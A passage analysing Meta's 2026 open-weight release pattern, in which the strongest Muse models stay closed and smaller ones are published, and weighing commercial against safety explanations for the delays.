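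Wang has come closest to stating a rule. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports him as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. All of Meta's releases in 2026 fit this rule. In April, Meta kept Muse Spark, its best model at the time, closed. In August, it opened a much smaller one. It had promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", but published them nine weeks later, when it had something better to sell.

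The delay also has an innocent explanation, because the extra safety training must have taken time. Meta has both safety and commercial reasons to keep its newest model closed for a while. It can learn how people misuse the model, fix the problems it finds and earn money before anyone else can host it. OpenAI and Google also keep their strongest models closed and release weaker ones openly, so Meta's approach is now fairly close to theirs, though it gives away a much larger model.

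Meta's decision on whether to publish the weights of Muse Wonder will help separate the two motives. If it publishes them as soon as it has a stronger model, regardless of the test results, the rule is mostly commercial. If it refuses to publish them even after free competitors have caught up, and reports that the model became dangerous when its testers retrained it, that would be much better evidence for Wang's explanation than anything Meta released in 2026.
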